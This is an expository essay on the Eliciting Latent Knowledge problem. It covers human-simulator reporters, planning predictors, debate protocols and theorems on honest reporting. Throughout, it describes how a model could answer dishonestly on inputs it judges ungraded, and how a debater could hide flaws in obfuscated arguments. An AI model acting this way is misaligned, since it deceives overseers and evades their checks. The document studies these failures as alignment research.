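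The scratchspace is different because the predictor has no opponent there. It can confirm that a sequence of calculations reaches a given score by running that one sequence. Proving that no other sequence does better may require running all 1,000,000, unless the score is the best possible. The owner doesn't need that proof, because they only want to know what the calculation revealed about the diamond.

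### When the search predicts what people will think

So far, the simulator has had to compute the viewer's beliefs itself. But the SmartVault's planner scores plans by predicted human ratings, which depend on what people would believe after watching the footage. A reporter that can read the planner's state may find the viewer's belief already computed for the chosen plan. In the illustration, the simulator's computation might fall from 300 units to 1, and it would then need less than the translator even for the question of whether the diamond is there at the end.

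The same can happen inside a predictor that plans its answers. If people grade the answers and the predictor plans to get a low loss, it has to score each possible answer by the grade a person would give it.

A predicted rating can differ from a predicted belief. People might dislike the footage because the vault has flooded, even though the diamond is still there. Suppose this happens in 1% of training episodes, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and the speed penalty is 0.0001 per unit. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the rating is high uses 49 fewer units than the translator, which lowers its penalty by 0.0049. Its mistakes add 0.01, so the translator has the lower total penalty. But if the rating model computes "the viewer thinks the diamond is there" as an intermediate step, a reporter can read that belief directly and avoid the mistakes, and the translator then has the higher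 total penalty.

The downstream penalty, which also counts the predictor's work against a reporter, solves this when the reporter receives the chosen actions as an input, as in ARC's sample code. The translator's penalty is then 51 units, for running those actions through the model and translating the result. The simulator's penalty is 301 units, because it has to run the actions and also work out what the viewer would believe.

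But if the planning takes place inside the predictor, the chosen plan is a result of the search. Suppose the search scored 1,000,000 plans by predicted approval, using 301 units of computation for each. The downstream penalty then counts all 301 million units against any reporter that uses the chosen plan, including the units used to predict what people would believe. The simulator has almost nothing left to compute, while the translator still needs 50 units for translation. The penalty relies on the predictor computing people's beliefs late, but here the predictor needs them to choose the plan.

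### Sharing the predictor's model of people

Even a predictor that doesn't plan for approval needs a good model of human behaviour if the world it forecasts contains people. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter would plausibly reuse this model, and almost inevitably would if the two were trained together. Reuse makes the simulator shorter, because it doesn't need its own description of how people reason. They therefore warn against sharing parameters with the predictor to train the reporter on less data.

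Christiano had this case in mind when he first wrote about the problem. His later report with Cotra and Xu moves it to an appendix, mainly because it wouldn't be enough to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people. The reporter could still learn its own model, which may be simpler than translation. To prevent that, a training method would have to rely on something other than simplicity. The two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects, so Christiano and colleagues regard the one with its own model as the harder problem. It is also a simpler and more general counterexample, since it doesn't depend on whether the predictor models people.

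This reasoning is convincing for a simplicity penalty, but less so for a speed penalty when the predictor plans. Sharing a model's parameters doesn't make the model run faster, so a simulator that uses the predictor's model takes the same 300 units to work out a belief as one with its own model. A simulator that reads a belief the search has already computed takes 1 unit. A speed penalty can therefore favour the translator over a simulator with its own model but fail to favour it over one that reuses the predictor's results.

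### Inputs that could not occur in training

Planning creates another problem if the system chooses its answers for their effect on the loss. Christiano and colleagues consider training such a system on the ELK objective and hoping that it will use its inner model to answer honestly. They are somewhat sceptical, because a powerful enough model is likely to know whether an input could plausibly appear in the training set. If it reasons about how to get a low loss, its answers may go badly wrong on inputs that couldn't plausibly appear there.

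Let q be the probability that the planner assigns to the current input being a graded training example, and let a wrong answer add 1 to the loss. Giving the answer that the graders consider correct lowers the expected loss by q. This gives the planner a strong reason to choose that answer if q is a half, but hardly any if q is one in a billion. If q is zero, every answer has the same expected loss, so the choice may depend on how the search happens to break ties. A speed penalty doesn't change this, because it too applies only during training. A translator that just applies a learned dictionary gives the same answer whatever q is.

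Unfortunately, the inputs that matter most may be the easiest to recognise. Trainers try to ask only questions that people can answer confidently. A predictor that understands the transistor attack, and predicts that people don't, can infer that nobody would have labelled such an episode correctly. If it thinks the episode might be in the training set with a wrong label, its best plan is to repeat the mistake. If it is sure the episode isn't there, nothing in the loss favours an honest answer.

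Christiano and colleagues propose training some reporters, where possible, on data held out from the predictor. This should make the predictor less sure what human evaluators can detect, and so less confident that a false answer would go unnoticed. The method offers little protection if the predictor can tell that no person will grade the answer.

The worry is a conjecture about systems more capable than any ARC had when it wrote the report. Christiano and colleagues say only that it seems "quite possible". They also suspect it explains some of their other difficulties. The early-stopping reporter, which decides how far to read, is already a simple kind of planner. Christiano and colleagues think their techniques may be close to solving ontology identification, with most of the remaining complications coming from learned optimization of this kind.

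### Knowledge on the scratchspace

A translator that reads the inner model correctly can still miss what the predictor has computed, because the predictor may use its scratchspace to run an algorithm that acquires its own knowledge. For example, suppose the sprinklers flood the vault, and the predictor uses its scratchspace to run a simulation of the water that tracks the diamond as it washes into a drain. The inner model may have predicted only that running this simulation would produce an accurate forecast. A translator that read only the inner model could then report that the simulation was reliable, but not that the diamond was in the drain.

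The predictor therefore has at least two places where latent knowledge can arise, which Christiano and colleagues describe as two smaller ELK problems instead of one large one. A realistic AI would probably contain many inner models mixed together in a complicated way, but Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why this should make the problem impossible.

The translator also takes longer with each additional place. If it needs 50 units to read each place and can't tell in advance which one tracks the diamond, two places take 100 units and seven take 350. The simulator needs only the forecast footage, so it still takes 300.

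The algorithm on the scratchspace may also be nothing like the predictor that wrote it. A predictor more intelligent than its builders might design a new kind of AI and run it on an external computer. A reporter would then have to find out what this new AI knew, even if its design had little in common with machine learning. Christiano and colleagues leave that problem to future people and AI systems. For now, they ask only that a predictor able to invent such an algorithm be motivated to solve the alignment problem for it. They are confident that imitative generalization would motivate the predictor to do this, but less sure about the other methods they propose.

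## A predictor that trains a new model for each input

A predictor could also use its scratchspace to train another model, such as a small, fast model of how the objects in the scene interact. Christiano and colleagues call this "learned learning". Gradient descent trains the predictor once, and the predictor then trains a new model for each input.

For simplicity, they assume that this inner training also produces a Bayes net. The new net may contain facts that the rest of the predictor lacks. Suppose a thief has arranged mirrors in the vault, and the predictor trains a small net on how light moves between them. That net may represent the diamond as sitting on a shelf outside the camera's view, while the predictor's other variables represent only what the camera will show.

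### A new dictionary each time

A stored rule such as "the diamond is in the room if variables 38 and 187 are equal" is useless for a net the predictor has just trained, because the new net may represent the diamond in different variables. The net for the mirrors might use variable 12, and a net for a flooded room might use a pattern across forty variables that describe currents. The reporter can't store a rule for every net, because many of the nets are for inputs that come up only after the reporter's training has ended.

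If every inner training run started from the same partly trained net, most variables might keep their meanings across runs, and one dictionary might be enough. ARC is concerned with the case where they don't. The reporter then has to work out how the inner net corresponds to the human's net separately for each input, which is a small ELK problem. To solve it, the reporter has to train an inner reporter, ask it the question, and combine the answer with whatever other information the predictor has.

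Training an inner reporter for each input needn't slow the system down much, because the predictor already solves a learning problem for every input. If training the inner net takes a trillion steps and training the inner reporter takes 5% as many (invented numbers), the reporter adds 50 billion steps. But nobody can stop the computation to label data for the inner reporter, so the outer reporter must have learned enough about people to supply the labels itself.

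### The meta-human-simulator

The outer reporter could apply a solution to ELK inside the predictor, training the inner reporter by a method that produces direct translators and then passing on the inner reporter's answer. It could instead be a *meta-human-simulator*, which uses plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would.

Both train a new inner reporter for every input, and both answer the training questions correctly. In the vault with the mirrors, the first finds the diamond's position in the inner net and answers that it is on the shelf. The meta-human-simulator answers that the diamond is on its pedestal, because a viewer would think so.

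Christiano and colleagues point out that researchers are working hard to find an alternative to plain gradient descent, and would have to deliberately choose to use it. If training selects a reporter only for low loss, there is no obvious reason to expect the reporter to find and use such an alternative.

The ordinary human simulator is also still a concern. It uses the footage and ignores the inner net, so it needs no inner training. The meta-human-simulator becomes the main concern once trainers have found data or penalties that rule out the ordinary one.

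### What the penalties reach

The two reporters that train inside the predictor are nearly equal in length, but a simplicity penalty slightly favours the meta-human-simulator. Both have to specify how to find the inner net, how to run gradient descent, and how people judge answers. The honest reporter also has to specify the ELK method. If the shared part takes 13,000 bits and the method takes 500 (again, invented numbers), the honest reporter takes 13,500 bits and the meta-human-simulator takes 13,000. Neither stores a dictionary, so a larger predictor doesn't make the honest reporter much longer, whereas it did in the Game of Life.

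A speed penalty depends mainly on the inner training. Suppose each training update takes three times as many steps as one answer, and the inner translator answers faster but is harder to find.

| | Inner simulator | Inner translator |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per answer | 3 million | 1 million |
| Updates needed in training | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps for the training run | 9 billion | 15 billion |
| Total for one question | 9.003 billion | 15.001 billion |

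If the inner training run had its own speed penalty on answers, that penalty would favour the translator, which answers in a third of the time the simulator takes. But a penalty on the outer reporter counts the whole training run, so it favours the simulator. The translator takes 6 billion more steps to train and saves 2 million per answer, so training it would reduce the total number of steps only if the reporter reused it for more than 3,000 questions about the same net. But Christiano and colleagues apply their penalty to each question separately. The result would be different if the translator were easier to find than the simulator, but nobody has shown that it is.

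The downstream penalty doesn't change the comparison. Both inner reporters read the inner net, which took the predictor a trillion steps to train, so the penalty adds those trillion steps to both totals.

Penalizing a reporter for working with many predictors also becomes less effective, because the penalty relies on the translator having a stored dictionary. A reporter that makes a new dictionary for each net can work with many predictors, much as a simulator can.

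### Leaving the method as it is

ARC's simplest remedy is to do nothing extra and hope that the solution to ELK is "reflective", meaning that it carries over unchanged from the outer training to the inner. For example, if training rewards the outer reporter for reading early variables in the predictor, that reporter might train an inner reporter that reads early variables in the inner net.

Christiano and colleagues don't find this particularly plausible for the downstream penalty or any of their other proposals. Their reason for the downstream penalty, also given in the table, is that finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it once.

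They still regard reflectiveness as a sign of a good method, but they don't look for it directly. They understand ontology identification much better, so they think they are more likely to solve that first and then find that the solution is reflective. For a predictor that plans with an inner model, doing nothing may fail on inputs when the planner detects that nobody will grade them.

### Giving people the inner model

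Imitative generalization changes what the trainers search for. They look for an addition to people's own picture of the world that would let people make good forecasts, in three steps:

1. They define a set of possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
2. They train a model to predict what people would forecast, with help from AI assistants, after adopting a given change.
3. They search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty on changes that people find implausible.

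In learned learning, the useful information is where the inner training happens and how to read the resulting net. People with this information could apply their ELK method directly to the inner net and answer questions they couldn't label before. The outer reporter could learn from those answers to apply ELK inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues hope that learning where the inner training happens is easier than learning how to train a good inner reporter, since the second task includes the first.

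For a predictor that plans, the trainers would search for the inner model itself, in a form people can use. The inner model should be simpler than the whole predictor, which has to contain it. Iterated amplification, a method in which AI assistants split a task into parts small enough for people to evaluate, might then let people use the inner model as effectively as the predictor does. Gradient descent would learn the inner model directly, so an ELK method could work on it without having to find it inside the predictor.

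The weakness is that the best model may contain no familiar concepts. It may have no variables for "diamond" and "robber", or it may have them with different meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then forecast the footage perfectly and still not know how to tell where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules itself, but with the code, people might match it to everyday objects in a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. ARC wants to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, but doesn't know how to.

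This is another case of ontology identification, and it is what got Christiano interested in that problem. He worried that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own goals, so he looked for ways to learn what the agent knows instead of learning the agent itself. But if the agent cares about something that is simple only in its own terms, people who have learned what it knows may still be unable to tell whether its plans are dangerous.

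Another weakness is that putting knowledge into a form people can use may take more computation than building it directly into a network. If so, developers who skip this step will have more capable systems.

### Knowing whatever the computation knows

In 2019, Christiano proposed a requirement that covers inner models even if nobody has located them. He called a question-answering system *ascription universal* if, for every computation C, a version of the system only slightly more powerful than C is better informed than C. The system may use C as a hint, for instance by reading the weights and activations when C is a neural network.

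"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact can still make some of one's other beliefs less accurate. Christiano therefore defines it from the point of view of an observer who has to decide which of the two to believe. Let E stand for the observer's expectations and E_A for the system's. The system dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[ E_A[X] | Φ ]

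Here Φ can be any simple fact about what the system and C believe. For example, let X be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the observer learns that the system assigns a 14% probability to the diamond being there and C assigns 98%. If the system dominates C, the observer's estimate should be about 14%, and C's estimate should make no difference.

A computation's output may not include its beliefs, so someone has to infer them. One can treat its answers as its beliefs, work out what beliefs would make sense of its choices, or ask how its output would have changed if the facts had been different. The system has to be better informed than C under every reasonable method of inferring beliefs. Christiano says "reasonable" is the least formal part of his definition.

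Learned learning is one of his main examples. C searches for a simple program that labels a set of images correctly, then runs the program on a new image. If the program relies on a rule that nobody understands, the system must still take the rule into account, because the rule's success so far is a reason to trust it. A meta-human-simulator wouldn't meet this requirement, because an observer who knew that it predicted the diamond was on the pedestal and that the inner net predicted it was on the shelf would believe the net.

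Christiano was tentatively optimistic about programs that design other programs, since a system that understands why the first program trusts the second is well placed to understand the second. He was more worried about opaque models that simply work. The system would have to guess how the model's variables relate to the world and test the guess against what it already knows. He hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the model, but called his reasoning speculative. A system may also be universal for one person but not for another who knows more.

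### Asking for a certificate

ARC's remaining remedy is to ask the predictor for a certificate, evidence that its answer is good. In a sense, any solution to ELK provides one. If f is the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well, that is a reason to trust its answer to a new question. Trainers would normally find the fastest reporter themselves, but here the predictor would find the fastest inner reporter and present the fact that it is the fastest as evidence. A planner could do the same for its inner model.

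Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but say there are "huge questions and uncertainties". They expect a realistic certificate to combine evidence from the inner and outer training.

One difficulty is checking the certificate. People can test whether f answers well by asking it questions whose answers they know, but the inner simulator passes that test too. The claim that no faster function does as well might distinguish the translator, but proving it requires ruling out every faster function, and the full argument could be far too long for a person to read.

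Debate is a method for checking arguments of this length. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks which of these to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. The judge sees only one path through the argument, but a dishonest debater should still lose because the opponent will choose the path that leads to the flaw.

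### Flaws that neither side can find

This assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number with no known factors. The honest debater shows that it has factors by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could tell which one for every X would be able to factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps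 must be wrong but it is impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they used in their experiments.

In this recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the smaller claim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

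Honest arguments could look much the same. One tree of claims had about 30 entries when less than half of it was written out. In the honest trees, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a claim at the end of a branch was about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of these claims for the honest side to win.

Checking steps at random works only if the argument is short or has many flaws. Suppose an argument has a million steps. If one is wrong, checking a thousand at random finds it 0.1% of the time. If a tenth are wrong, checking 44 finds at least one about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

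The problem is especially relevant to learned learning because debate verifies only one of the two ways of knowing that Barnes and Christiano distinguish. It can check step-by-step reasoning, but not what a model has learned by generalising from data. Long experience may justify an expert in being 90% sure of an answer, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could follow. The predictor may be in the same position with a net it has just trained. The net fits the data, but there may be no shorter explanation of why its account of the mirrors is right.

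### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer form of debate that reduces the advantage of hiding a flaw, because the opponent doesn't have to find it. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover earns a reward for being right about the direction, and the reward grows with the estimator's error.

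Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and nine times out of ten it picks a true one, so the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, and there is hardly any reward left. In the last round, humans judge whether the estimator was right.

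The protocol's guarantee for honest provers assumes that the argument is *provable* and *ρ-stable*. An argument is provable if the prover can correctly answer the original question and every smaller question in the argument. It is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to switch sides. If the errors are spread evenly, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong when the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, because if each claim is wrong 1% of the time and no two are wrong together, the conclusion fails 10% of the time.

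The main theorem concerns an argument with d levels and q smaller claims at each split. It has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the argument is provable and ρ-stable, each for all but a fraction γ of inputs, there is a prover whose expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, on all but a fraction 2γ of inputs.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to at most (the fraction of inputs it gets right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

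The second part doesn't need stability. The estimator can make η arbitrarily small by using more computation, up to about q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations for an input of length n. Some of these operations may consult the prover.

For example, if ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover gets at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, on nearly all inputs. A prover that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.0023 + η on average, so the theorem guarantees that the honest prover gets more only if η is below about 0.0016. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 when q is 3 and about a billion when q is 10, which is why each split in the protocol has to be small.

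Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, compared with q^d if the opponent picks claims at random. With ten claims per split, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. If every claim has to be true, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent, with corrections that depend on the true answers, which would take exponential computation to get. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the original theorem. The first version defined stability with conditional probabilities, and the corrected version uses the overall probability that each claim is wrong.

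Stability seriously restricts what a certificate can establish about an inner reporter. "It answers most test questions correctly" is a stable claim because a few mistakes wouldn't make it false, but it is equally true of the inner simulator. "No faster function does as well" is false if a single faster function does as well, so an argument that rules out faster functions group by group is unstable. The protocol would tend to reject the claim even if it were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and they suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest. That would help only if someone could state "no faster function does as well" precisely enough to prove it.

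Provability may be just as hard to satisfy. The inner net may track the diamond correctly in its own terms, while the predictor can't answer the smaller questions people would need to ask to check that it does.

### Reasons instead of arguments

The approach that ARC was probably most excited about in 2021 was to examine why a reporter's answers fit together, rather than to have the predictor argue for its answers. People usually expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. A translator's answers follow this pattern because the predictor's own variables do, while a human simulator's answers follow it largely because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent.

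Christiano and colleagues think of a "reason" as a way of verifying such a pattern. The simplest reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing that the pattern holds. A better reason might be that the model has a neuron for "diamond in the room at minute 10", another for minute 11, and a large weight between them.

Trainers would look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and could prefer reasons that are simple or that depend on the predictor more than on the reporter. They could also ask how much more likely the reason would be if the reporter had matched the human's concepts to the right parts of the predictor. Suppose the prior odds of such a match are one in a million, and the reason is 100 million times as likely with a match as with a random reporter. The odds of a match are then 100 to 1. But if the reporter contains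 a search for consistent stories, that search explains the consistency without a match, and most of this evidence disappears. ARC admitted that it could not yet define a reason precisely.

In principle, this would expose a meta-human-simulator. Its inner reporter's answers are consistent with each other because the inner training selected for answers people would accept, whereas an inner translator's answers, at least to questions outside its training data, are consistent because of the structure of the inner net.

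But someone would have to find a new reason for every net. This is also a problem for ARC's later plan to detect tampering by checking whether the forecast shows a diamond for the normal reason. If the reason involves particular variables in the inner net, it may be different for every input, and then every forecast will look abnormal. If the reason is only that the predictor trained a net and the net predicted a picture of a diamond, it applies equally well to the vault with the mirrors. A useful reason would be that the picture came from the part of the net that represents the diamond on its pedestal, but the detector has to solve the same small ELK problem as the reporter to find that part.

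## Proofs and arguments that training cannot single out the translator

The remedies so far are meant to select the direct translator from among reporters that give the same answers in training. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that correct feedback alone can't reliably do this. Their setting is much simpler than those in the last few sections, because the AI and its developers share all their concepts and reasoning takes no time. Another argument, from mathematical logic, is about what the reporter's words refer to, even if the reporter is honest.

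### The setting

Friedl and colleagues describe the world with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added variables for an agent's decisions and for its utilities, which record its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing. Variables the agent doesn't see are latent for it. The developers can see their own set of variables, and the training reward can depend only on those.

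A change of circumstances replaces the rule that sets one or more variables. For example, the transistor attack in the SmartVault might go from never happening to happening every night. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that takes such a change and returns a policy. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of circumstances if its policy in each of them earns the highest possible expected reward. A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.

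The agent's beliefs are a second diagram of the world, which may contain wrong arrows or probabilities. Friedl and colleagues assume that this diagram has the same variables as the true one and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it sees. An answer is *honest* if it names the value that is most likely according to the agent's diagram, and *truthful* if it names the actual value. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken call and passes it on is honest but not truthful. So is one who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks the linesman took a bribe.

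This is a coarser standard than the one the direct translator met in earlier examples. The honest answer is "it's gone" whether the predictor gives the diamond a 14% or a 49% chance of being there.

For capable agents, honesty and truthfulness coincide whenever the agent's observations determine the answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if an agent's expected reward is always within δ of the best possible, the probabilities in its diagram are off by at most Cδ for some constant C. When the observations determine the answer, the right answer has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. Its best guess is therefore right if Cδ is below a half. If C were 20 and δ were 0.01, the agent would be at least 80% sure of the truth.

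So rewarding true answers looks like a way to get honest ones. The trouble starts outside the training data.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the evaluator grades answers correctly in all the training circumstances but would be wrong in some others. The theorem states that if a training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce one that reports what the evaluator believes instead of an honest one. Friedl and colleagues call the agent that reports the evaluator's beliefs an evaluation simulator rather than a human simulator, since the evaluator needn't be human.

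In a simplified SmartVault example, the evaluator sees only the camera and trusts it, while the reporter also sees the vault's actions.

| Episode | Camera shows | Diamond | Evaluator believes | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | diamond | there | there | "there" | "there" |
| Clumsy theft (training) | empty stand | gone | gone | "gone" | "gone" |
| Transistor attack (new) | diamond | gone | there | "gone" | "there" |

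The proof goes as follows.

1. Define two goals. One rewards the most likely truth about the diamond, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator.
2. In the two training episodes, the evaluator is right, so the same policies are best for both goals.
3. Take an agent that has an accurate picture of the vault and always does what is best for agreeing with the evaluator. It also gets full marks for truth throughout training.
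4. Now let the transistor attack happen. This agent works out that the diamond is gone and answers "there". It understands the situation perfectly well, so this isn't a failure of capability.
5. A strategy that is indifferent between agents with full marks may produce this one.

Step 5 follows almost directly from the definition of indifference, which is that *for all the developers know*, the algorithm may output either agent. The earlier steps are more substantive because they make ARC's original worry precise. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it would cover both a strategy that produced a simulator once in a million runs and one that produced it every time.

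The formal version also shows that the tie doesn't depend on translation being hard. Feedback can't guarantee an honest agent even in this setting, where there is nothing to translate, the labels are perfect, and everyone reasons ideally.

### Mistakes with a pattern

A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion. If, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, then *every* robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

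If the evaluator mislabels 10% of episodes at random, an honest agent is still optimal, because the truth is still the best guess at what the label will be. But if the evaluator is always wrong when the camera flickers, which happens in one episode in 10,000, an agent that copies the mistake earns an average reward of 1, while an honest agent earns 0.9999. The honest agent is then not optimal, so it isn't robustly capable under the theorem's definition.

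This depends on exact optimality, which real training doesn't reach. A commenter under *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objected to a similar claim, that only a reward that judges honesty perfectly could produce an honest reporter. The commenter saw no reason why a model given mostly correct rewards for honesty couldn't learn to connect its picture of the world to its answers.

The companion theorem also has technical conditions. It holds for "almost all" environments where the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer doesn't affect anything else that determines the reward. A vault that changes its locks in response to the reporter's answer could violate the second condition. The main theorem doesn't need either condition, because its proof only requires that the dishonest agent exists.

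### Which training signals it covers

Friedl and colleagues say their result covers feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour. They don't model running time or description length. The entries marked "inferred" below follow from their definitions but aren't claims they make.

| Training signal | Does the theorem apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for answers | Yes, if nothing else separates the agents | Stated |
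| Checks on the reporter's internals | Only if a simulator can pass them equally well | Inferred |
| Speed penalty | Only if the reporters tie, or the developers can't tell which is faster | Inferred |
| Simplicity penalty | Only if the reporters tie, or the developers can't tell which is shorter | Inferred |

With the penalties, training can therefore fall outside the theorem. In the Game of Life illustration, both penalties favoured the translator for small patterns and the simulator for large ones. Training isn't indifferent in either case, but for large patterns it reliably produces the simulator, which is worse than a tie. The theorem still applies if developers don't know which side of the crossing point they are on, because it defines indifference by what they know.

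Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability tools as future work. The theorem still applies to such feedback if a simulator can pass the same checks as the translator, and the obfuscated simulator that the Alignment Research Center described might pass them.

### Does a predictor that searches fit the setting?

Friedl and colleagues note that one agent might know more than another because it is better at mathematics or has more computing power, but they set this aside and assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. They don't discuss search, so what follows is also inference.

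A predictor that lists every possible world fits the assumption well, because using a model optimally amounts to doing that. The assumption also makes it easy to find a hidden cause. An agent that saw the encrypted note would know what it said without trying a trillion keys, and so would an evaluator who saw the same note. Neither would ever mistake a Carmichael number for a prime. The best argument for a speed penalty was that the translator can read a witness the simulator has to search for, but under this assumption neither has to search. Shared variables have the same effect on the simplicity penalty, because the translator needs no dictionary.

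Planning is a borderline case. The diagram can represent the predictor's beliefs about the plan it chose, but questions in this setting can only be about the value of a variable, which rules out "What would have happened under the plan you rejected?" A predictor that trains a new model for each input fits this setting even less well, because it creates variables that the shared diagram lacks.

The core of the proof still applies to all of these. It requires two ways of answering that agree in every training episode and disagree somewhere else, regardless of how the predictor reached its beliefs. Search can matter by making one of the two ways slower or longer than the other, but the theorem cannot represent differences in speed or length.

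### Answers that come out true

Even if trainers had a guarantee that the reporter never gives an answer that is false according to its own dictionary, the dictionary could still be wrong.

In mathematical logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each predicate. An interpretation that makes every sentence on a list true is a *model* of that list. A list usually has many models, and the sentences alone don't determine which one the speaker meant. For ELK, the sentences are people's answers, the objects are parts of the predictor's network, and the translator's dictionary is the interpretation. Training selects for a dictionary that makes the answers true. If mapping "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs does this as well as the intended mapping, the answers provide no basis for choosing between them.

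In a small invented example, the predictor's state consists of ten on-off variables, so there are 1,024 possible states, and people have said whether the diamond is there in 100 of them. If "the diamond is there" may correspond to any set of states, then 2^924 dictionaries agree with all 100 answers. For each state that people haven't labelled, exactly half of these dictionaries give "yes".

If dictionaries may read only a single variable or its opposite, there are 20 of them. An unrelated variable would match all 100 answers by luck about once in 10^30 tries, so this restriction gets rid of the eggs. But one of the ten variables may record whether the camera shows a diamond. A dictionary that reads that variable would be a crude human simulator, and in training it would match the answers as well as one that reads the right variable.

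A dictionary can also be a procedure in which the reporter works out what a person would say, then builds an interpretation of the network that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, and logicians know how to construct one. But that model can be any collection of objects, possibly an infinite one, so the theorem doesn't prove that a given network has enough parts. Where the construction works, the reporter looks like a translator but is no more informative than a simulator.

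Both penalties should count against it, since it does everything the simulator does and also builds a dictionary. It would mainly be a danger if trainers required every answer to come with a reading of the predictor's internals.

Search over models probably makes scrambled dictionaries more common, because the reporter can test each new dictionary only on the answers about a single input.

### How far simplicity helps

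Testing how a network responds to interference might help rule out scrambled dictionaries. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of test. Researchers propose a map between the network's activations and the steps of some algorithm. They then replace some of the activations with values from a run on a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running that algorithm.

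If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, some map passes the test for any network and any algorithm. The proof needs a few assumptions, for example that different inputs always give different activations. Sutter and colleagues also ran the test on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their maps passed 100% of the time for an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence. So even if a dictionary gets the effects of interventions right, the network may not have the concept.

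As training went on, though, simpler maps were enough to pass the test perfectly. This gives some support for a simplicity penalty, because a simple map that works is better evidence of a real concept than a complex one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also cites work that used only linear maps and no labels to find truth-related directions in networks. But there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

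Choosing the simplest description does not always give the intended reading either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's values. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly behaves just like someone who has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for it, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Some of the shortest descriptions are useless, such as one where the person has no goals and follows a list of actions. That description is short because it contains hardly anything beyond what every description needs to reproduce the behaviour.

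This is only an analogy, because the observer has nothing like the trainer's correct answers about some diamonds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that no amount of observation can supply. In ELK, the corresponding assumption would be about how networks represent things.

### What each argument leaves possible

Friedl and colleagues take the meaning of "diamond" as given and show that the reporter may aim at the wrong target, the evaluator's belief. The argument from logic shows that the reporter may have the wrong meaning of "diamond" even when the target is given, so fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

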